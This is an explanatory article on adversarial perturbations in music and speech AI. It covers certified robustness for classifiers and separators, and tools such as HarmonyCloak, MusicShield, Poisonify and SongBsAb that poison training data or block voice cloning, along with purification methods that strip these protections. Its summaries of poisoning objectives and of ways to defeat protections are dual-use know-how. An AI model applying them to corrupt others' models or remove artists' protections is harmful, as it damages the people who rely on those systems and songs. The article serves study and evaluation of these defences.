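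An ordinary denoiser cannot replace a purifier. In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), a denoiser trained on background noise failed to remove perturbations designed to hide a speaker's identity. A purifier for music would need training on music, and it could damage the faint details that a classifier uses to tell similar instruments apart.

### What a guarantee says about a classifier

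Attacks can show that a defence fails but can't prove that it works. Randomised smoothing provides a proof for perturbations up to a certain size. The program makes thousands of copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

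R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change that answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a cautious estimate, above one half, of how often the winning label comes up. Φ⁻¹ converts this share to a number of standard deviations, such as 1.28 for 90 percent and 3.09 for 99.9 percent.

The guarantee covers every possible attack within the limit, so obfuscated gradients can't produce a false result. The label can still be wrong, however, and the guarantee gives little protection against equalisation or retuning, whose L2 norm can be very large. Because p is estimated from a sample of copies, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, typically one in a thousand.

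The audio results so far cover only tiny perturbations. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applied smoothing to a classifier of environmental sounds. Depending on the noise level, between 65.5 and 68.7 percent of clips received the correct label with a guarantee. But the typical guarantee covered only perturbations between 73 and 91 dB below the recording. A perturbation 73 dB below the recording has about 0.02 percent of its amplitude, while attacks on instrument classifiers used around 1 percent.

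The length of the recording is a large part of the problem. With 10,000 noisy copies, R can't exceed about 3.2σ, and the typical clip reached this maximum. For a recording with n samples, it follows that

SNR covered by the guarantee = SNR of the added noise + 20 · log₁₀(√n / 3.2)

The last term is 39 dB for the study's five-second clips, which have 80,000 samples, so a guarantee at 40 dB would need noise almost as loud as the recording. For a ten-second clip with 320,000 samples, the noise would have to be about 5 dB louder than the recording. Using 100,000 copies instead of 10,000 would lower the required noise by only about 1.5 dB.

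Wu and colleagues combined smoothing with their purifier and guaranteed correct answers for 40 percent of spoken digits against any perturbation up to size R = 0.25. Purification alone kept 84 percent accuracy against actual attacks of nearly the same size. Most of the gap probably comes from the loud noise that smoothing added, since the smoothed classifier got only 45 percent right even without a perturbation.

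A guarantee also applies only to the kind of input that received the noise. When Park and colleagues added noise to mel spectrograms instead of waveforms, the share of guaranteed clips at the highest noise level rose from 65.5 to 68.4 percent. But that guarantee covers changes to the spectrogram's values, and there is no simple way to convert the size of those changes to a level of noise in the recording.

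### What a guarantee would say about a separator

A separator has no label to protect, so a guarantee has to limit how much its stems can change. One way is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

holds for every recording x and perturbation δ. Suppose K is 1, the voice has half the mixture's amplitude, and the perturbation is 40 dB below the mixture. The vocal stem can then change by at most 2 percent of the voice's amplitude. If its SDR was 10 dB, it can't fall below about 9.5 dB. By contrast, the attack on Demucs changed the stem by roughly three quarters of the voice's amplitude, using a perturbation with 1.4 percent of the mixture's. For a voice at half the mixture's amplitude, that means K is at least about 27.

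The design of many separators does not guarantee such a bound. *LipsAM* (Matsumoto, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) shows this for masks that change magnitudes but not phase. If a small perturbation changes the mask's weight in a spectrogram cell by 0.01, the output changes by 0.01 times the cell's level, so the effect grows without limit as the cell gets louder. Their solution pushes the weight towards 1 in very loud cells, so that it stops varying there. Digital audio has a maximum level, so an ordinary mask may still have a finite K in practice, but it could be large. Matsumoto and colleagues tested their design on removing echo from speech, not on separating music or resisting attacks.

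The closest thing to a guaranteed music separator is a denoiser. *Design of Robust Complex-Valued Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Neacșu, Ciubotaru and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to remove white noise from music while keeping K at 0.93. An attack lowered its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the highest possible signal level with the remaining error, from 29.0 to 28.7 dB. A similar network without a limit on K fell from 30.2 to 22.1 dB, so the limited network scored about 1.2 dB lower on unattacked recordings. *Signal Denoising Using a New Class of Robust Neural Networks* (Neacsu, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier music denoiser with a limited K, which fell from 26.2 to 25.4 dB in the same comparison.

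Neacșu and colleagues mention source separation as a possible extension. It would probably be harder than denoising, because a denoiser's output stays close to its input, while a separator's choice between labelling a loud sound as voice or guitar may depend on a faint cue. A low K would limit how much that cue could change the output.

*Center Smoothing* (2021) defends a network by running it on many noisy copies of an input and finding the smallest region that contains at least half of the outputs. It returns the centre of that region and guarantees that the result will stay within a stated distance for any input change up to a given size. Using it on a source separator would mean separating thousands of noisy copies of each song, which would be slow and would probably make the stems worse.

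No published music separator appears to have been trained to resist attacks or to come with a guarantee of robustness. The term "adversarial training" can mislead here, because in source separation it also means training a separator alongside a second network that tries to tell separated stems from real ones. *Adversarial Semi-Supervised Audio Source Separation applied to Singing Voice Extraction* (Stoller, Ewert and Dixon, 2017) and *Adversarial Permutation Invariant Training for Universal Sound Separation* (2022) both use this method, which makes the stems more realistic but doesn't expose the separator to attacks. A developer could train a separator to resist attacks by computing perturbations with the method of Takahashi and colleagues during training and teaching the network to return the true stems despite them.

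## Perturbations used to protect recordings

Musicians can use these methods to protect their own songs, adding a perturbation before release so that other people's models fail on them. Takahashi and colleagues suggested this for separators in 2020. Interest has grown as companies have trained music generators on songs scraped from the internet. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Symphonic partners with ArtyShield to give artists tools that protect their music*, hacked source code from the generator company Suno listed YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius among the platforms it scraped.

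A musician might want to stop software from splitting a song into stems, to make software mislabel its instruments or genre, or to make the song useless or even harmful as training data. Success at one of these doesn't establish success at another. A perturbation that makes a classifier label a piano "flute" may have no effect on a separator, which doesn't name instruments. A separator or classifier has fixed parameters when it receives the song, but a generator in training changes its parameters in response to the song and many others, and the damage has to appear later in the music it generates. Effects can differ even between separators. Takahashi and Mitsufuji computed single perturbations that helped one separator and ruined the output of another.

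### HarmonyCloak and MusicShield

HarmonyCloak is meant to make songs useless as training data. Jian Liu and Syed Irfan Ali Meerza of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, developed it in 2024 with Lichao Sun of Lehigh University. Most attacks raise a model's loss, but HarmonyCloak lowers it. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) gives its objective for a generator f that predicts each piece of a song, xₜ, from the p pieces before it:

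min over θ and δ of −log Πₜ f_θ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₚ + δₜ₋ₚ), with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here θ stands for the generator's parameters and δ for the noise. The product is the probability that the generator assigns to the whole song, so the program looks for noise that makes every next piece easy to predict. When the generator assigns the right continuation a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and training adjusts the parameters noticeably. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and training hardly changes them, as if the generator had already learned the song.

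According to the Actuaries Institute's *Untrainable*, HarmonyCloak hides the noise by cutting the song into slices of about 10 milliseconds, finding the strongest frequency in each, and calculating how much noise that frequency can mask.

Accounts of the listening tests differ. *Harmony Unleashed* reports that 31 volunteers could not tell protected songs from originals, and that the output of three music generators got much worse after training on protected music. The AI Musicpreneur describes a test with about 50 people, one of whom heard changes in two of 15 samples. These may be different tests, and both are small.

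New Atlas' *HarmonyCloak slips silent poison into music to corrupt AI copies* presents two clips that the music generator MusicLM made from the same prompt for an indie rock track. MusicLM produced a bland but usable track after training on clean songs, but something close to random noise after training on protected versions of the same songs.

In that comparison, the generator seems to have been trained only on protected songs. A company that scrapes the internet would get a few protected songs among many unprotected ones. If the noise works as designed, the protected songs barely change the generator's parameters, and the generator learns from the rest as usual. That would still help a musician who wants to keep a song out of the model, but the effect is much closer to deleting the song from the training set than to poisoning the model.

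HarmonyCloak has two settings. One targets a particular generator, and New Atlas reports that it works better and that its effect survives MP3 compression. The other is supposed to work on a range of generators, including future ones. The report of MP3 survival covers only the first setting, so it offers little assurance to a musician who doesn't know which generator will train on the song.

HarmonyCloak also doesn't protect a song from people who give it to an already trained generator and ask for a remix. Liu's group designed its successor, MusicShield, to interfere with both training and editing. MusicShield moves a song's features towards those of a target track that sounds similar but belongs to a different genre. A generator asked to edit the song should then produce something closer to the target.

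The developers report tests on four generators (MusicLM, MusicGen, Jasco and Riffusion) and user studies with 470 music professionals and enthusiasts. They say that the protection withstands pitch shifting, equalisation, added noise and three kinds of compression. Their public summary has sound examples but no figures. In the training test, each generator learned from either the original or the protected version of FMA-small, the collection that Qin and Lerch used, and the developers steered every protected song towards the same target track. These conditions are favourable because in practice most songs would be unprotected, and different musicians' songs might steer the generator towards different targets.

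MusicShield is now a commercial product. Marketplace's *New tools make it harder for AI to train off copyrighted music* (2025) reported that Liu planned a test version for September 2025. *Protecting Creativity in the Age of AI* (Kilpatrick, 2026) reports that Liu's company ArtyShield, founded in August 2025, licensed the technology from the University of Tennessee Research Foundation and had partnered with the music distributor Symphonic by August 2026. Symphonic's clients can use MusicShield for free or pay for more protection. Symphonic describes protected songs as "virtually unchanged to human listeners", while ArtyShield makes the slightly stronger claim that listeners can't hear the changes.

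### Poisonify and Poison Pill

The musician Benn Jordan presented Poisonify in a YouTube video in April 2025. It perturbs a song so that an instrument classifier gives the wrong answer. Prinz and Flexer had already published attacks on an instrument classifier in 2020, and could choose which wrong label it gave, although the music technology site CDM wrote that Jordan's attack was novel as far as its writer knew. Jordan's contribution was to use such an attack against music generators.

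Wieduwilt summarises Jordan's reasoning in *How adversarial attacks in audio files give musicians new power*. Generators need to identify instruments to produce convincing music, so a generator that trains on many Poisonify files should get worse at identifying instruments in any music. This could happen if a company labels its scraped songs with a classifier and trains a generator on those labels. The classifier would label piano recordings "flute", and users who asked for a flute might get a piano. But the perturbation would have to fool the company's classifier, and quiet perturbations seldom transfer between sound classifiers. It would not affect labels from another source, such as the song's title or a human listener.

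Jordan's tests don't address this claim because they used protected songs as inputs to generators that had already finished training. He uploaded songs protected with HarmonyCloak and Poisonify to several services. Suno's continuations were poor, another service produced what he called "nightmare fuel", and MusicGen crashed. The crash could have had a cause unrelated to the perturbation. Jordan has not published an evaluation, so there is no success rate or comparison with ordinary noise of the same loudness.

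Poisonify needed about two hours on two high-end graphics processors to process 18 seconds of music. At that rate, a four-minute song would take more than a day and a 40-minute album about 11 days. Jordan estimated that the electricity for an album would cost $40 to $150. He also acknowledged that a protected song might turn up in unrelated playlists, because streaming services use instrument recognition to recommend music. Any tool that makes a song harder for software to interpret could have the same drawback.

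The start-up Poison Pill aims to make models misidentify genre. In MusicRadar's *With this poisoned music out there, we can bring AI firms to the negotiating table*, its founder, Ben Bowler, describes an indie track with faint added noise that resembles what a model associates with classical music. He claims that if many tracks contain such noise, future generators will produce random styles, and says he wants to protect 20 percent of independent music. He offers no test results, and his claim, like Jordan's, rests on the unproven assumption that noise that misleads a classifier will also damage a generator. At the time of the article, Bowler was looking for investors and talking to labels, and it is unclear what has become of the company since.

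### Protecting a singer's voice

The most detailed published evidence on protecting music concerns singing voice conversion, in which software takes a recording of one singer and produces the same melody and lyrics in another singer's voice. The software uses three encoders, which are networks that summarise a recording as numbers. One extracts the target singer's identity, and the other two extract the lyrics and pitch from the source recording. A decoder combines the results into the new recording.

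In *SongBsAb*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) perturb a singer's recordings to protect them from use as either a target or a source. If somebody uses a protected recording as the target, the identity encoder should detect a singer of the opposite gender who is as unlike the original as possible. If somebody uses it as the source, the lyric encoder should extract the wrong words. The researchers hide the noise using a masking threshold that accounts for both the backing track and the voice, since listeners normally hear the two together.

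They tested this on four conversion systems with Chinese and English singing. They counted a conversion as successful only if the output resembled the target singer and kept the lyrics. Protection reduced the success rate by 97 to 99 percent, at SNRs between about 26 and 32 dB. When 120 listeners compared converted voices with the target singer's, they judged the singers to be different in about 39 percent of answers for unprotected recordings and 97 percent for protected ones.

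However, these experiments leave out source separation, which matters for finished songs. Chen and colleagues assume that the voice and backing track are stored in separate channels. Their datasets contain only voices, so they added the same backing track, "Amazing Grace", to all of them. Someone who wants to clone a voice from an ordinary release has to run a source separator first, and the separator might remove part of the perturbation or distort it. An experimenter could test this by mixing the protected voices into songs and extracting them with HT-Demucs or BS-RoFormer before conversion.

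*My Music My Choice* perturbs the waveform of a song so that cloning software treats the vocal as a different one. Binghamton University's *Deepfake songs are exploding. This tool shuts them down* (2026) reports that the tool's developers tested it on 150 tracks in several genres and have yet to compare it with similar methods.

### Whether protection would last

The case for protecting songs in this way rests on four premises:

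1. The perturbation works on models that the musician has never seen.
2. It survives compression and deliberate cleaning.
3. Listeners can't hear it.
4. It keeps working after developers retrain their models.

All four have to hold for the same perturbation, and making it louder helps with the first two but works against the third.

Perturbations against separators rarely satisfy the first premise, but those that protect voices do better. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on several encoders at once and added a loss that makes the parts of the perturbation less dependent on one another. When the conversion system used an identity encoder that they had not attacked, listeners still judged the singers to be different in 91 percent of answers. Lyrics were harder to protect. Listeners found them unclear or at least partly wrong in 71 percent of answers when the lyric encoder was known,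 and in 56 percent when it was unknown.

Other tools lose more of their effect on systems they had no access to. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a speech protection tool called AntiFake against six voice-cloning systems. For four of them, at most 6 percent of the cloned voices fooled a speaker verification system, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person. For the two that AntiFake had no access to, 33 and 43 percent of the cloned voices did.

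Several of these perturbations survive ordinary MP3 compression, but deliberate removal is a much harder test. Fan and colleagues tried to remove three kinds of protective noise from speech with two diffusion models. The first, like the purifier that Wu and colleagues built for spoken digits, weakens the protection but also distorts the speaker's voice. The second repairs the distortion. They trained it to restore clean speech that had passed through the first model, so they didn't need examples of protected speech.

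The table shows how many cloned voices fooled one of two verification systems, averaged over the cloning systems tested. Without protection, every clone in the comparison had fooled at least one of the two.

| Protection | Protected speech | After Wu and colleagues' purifier | After Fan and colleagues' two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% | 40% | 66% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73% | 75% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66% | 72% |

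In a listening test with 20 people, voices cloned from cleaned recordings also sounded more like the real speaker than voices cloned from protected ones.

In response to the worry about an arms race, HarmonyCloak's developers say that the noise differs from song to song, so a company would need to know the settings for each one. But Fan and colleagues' method doesn't need the settings, or even the name of the protection tool. It learns what clean speech sounds like and makes every recording sound more like it.

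Whether this works on music is unknown. The second stage also uses a transcript of the speech, which an instrumental track doesn't have, but removing the transcript only lowered the average share of clones that fooled the verifier from 71 to 70 percent. A purifier for music would have to preserve far more varied sounds than one for speech, and no independent study appears to have tried one on HarmonyCloak or MusicShield.

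Chen and colleagues applied MP3 and AAC compression, white noise and Wu and colleagues' purifier to protected singing. This cleaning greatly weakened the protection of both the singer's identity, which fell from 88 percent to as little as 52 percent, and the lyrics, which fell from 92 percent to as little as 51 percent. Conversion success still fell by at least 87 percent, which at first seems to contradict Fan and colleagues' results, but a conversion counted as a failure if it lost either the identity or the lyrics. Some of the remaining protection may have been damage from the cleaning itself, since conversion works less well on degraded recordings.

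A musician could design the perturbation to survive a known purifier. Fan and colleagues tried this against their own purifier, and more than 80 percent of the cloned voices still fooled a verifier. But they tested only one protection and one cloning system, and had to approximate the gradients through the diffusion models, so a better-designed perturbation might survive.

The perturbations are quiet but not always inaudible. When Chen and colleagues asked 120 people whether songs contained background noise, they were less likely to call the protected songs clean than the unprotected ones, although most people who heard noise said it didn't affect their enjoyment. That is probably good enough for most musicians to release the protected songs. It doesn't support the stricter claim that nobody can hear a difference, especially since the listeners had no original for comparison.

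*SceneGuard* (2025) protects speech by mixing in audible background sounds that suit the setting, because purifiers can remove inaudible noise. It reports that the protection survives MP3 compression and gets stronger after denoising. Few musicians would accept audible background noise on a finished song.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because a released song can't be updated as models change. Chen and colleagues let an opponent retrain the encoders to give protected and original recordings the same features, and then retrain the decoder to match. The protection still prevented 69 percent of conversions, down from 100 percent, which is fairly robust for a single round. Chen and colleagues point out that musicians could respond with stronger perturbations, but that these wouldn't protect songs already downloaded.

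In *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a music generator from scratch on songs that included watermarks, hidden signals meant to identify a recording. The generator's output shifted noticeably, even with some watermarks that people can't hear. They also studied how the effect depends on the share of watermarked songs and on whether the watermark survives the tokenizer, which turns sound into codes for the generator. Such a shift could help a musician prove that a company used a song, but it is far from making the generator useless.

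### Raising the cost of scraping

Some supporters think perturbations can be useful even if companies can remove them. Bowler argues that companies depend on processing huge amounts of music cheaply, so if they have to check and clean every track, paying for a licence may become the better choice. Liu argues that perturbations act before a company uses the music, while the law usually helps only afterwards, slowly and at great expense.

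Bowler's argument holds only if cleaning is expensive or damages the music so much that it is no longer worth training on. Nobody seems to have measured either. A company might not need to find the protected songs, because it could purify its whole collection once and reuse the cleaned copies to train later generators. Loss of quality may be the greater obstacle. Fan and colleagues found that speech from earlier purifiers sounded muffled, and a generator trained on muffled songs would probably produce muffled music.

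A company could also discard any song it suspects of containing protective noise. That would satisfy a musician who only wants to stay out of the training data. But it would pressure the company to negotiate only if the discarded songs were hard to replace, and Bowler's target would leave 80 percent of independent music unprotected.

Protecting recordings is getting faster. Chen and colleagues needed an average of 287 seconds per recording on one graphics processor, and *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) reports protecting speech up to 45 times faster than earlier methods. But whenever a protection fails, musicians have to process their catalogues again and replace the files on every platform, while scrapers can keep their old copies.

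Fan and colleagues warn that current voice protection may give "a false sense of security". *CopyrightMeter* (2024) likewise found that 16 of 17 image protections against text-to-image models did not withstand attempts to defeat them. Press coverage has sometimes been more confident, as when Tapper (2025) wrote in *Musicians make an awful noise to thwart AI menace* that musicians "can now protect their work" from AI training with tools such as HarmonyCloak and Jordan's.

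The evidence supports using perturbations only to obstruct people who run a familiar cloning program on a protected voice without first trying to clean it. A singer who expects the noise to stop a company with its own models and time to experiment would be taking a risk if they turned down a contract that restricts AI training or published unaccompanied vocals they would otherwise have withheld.
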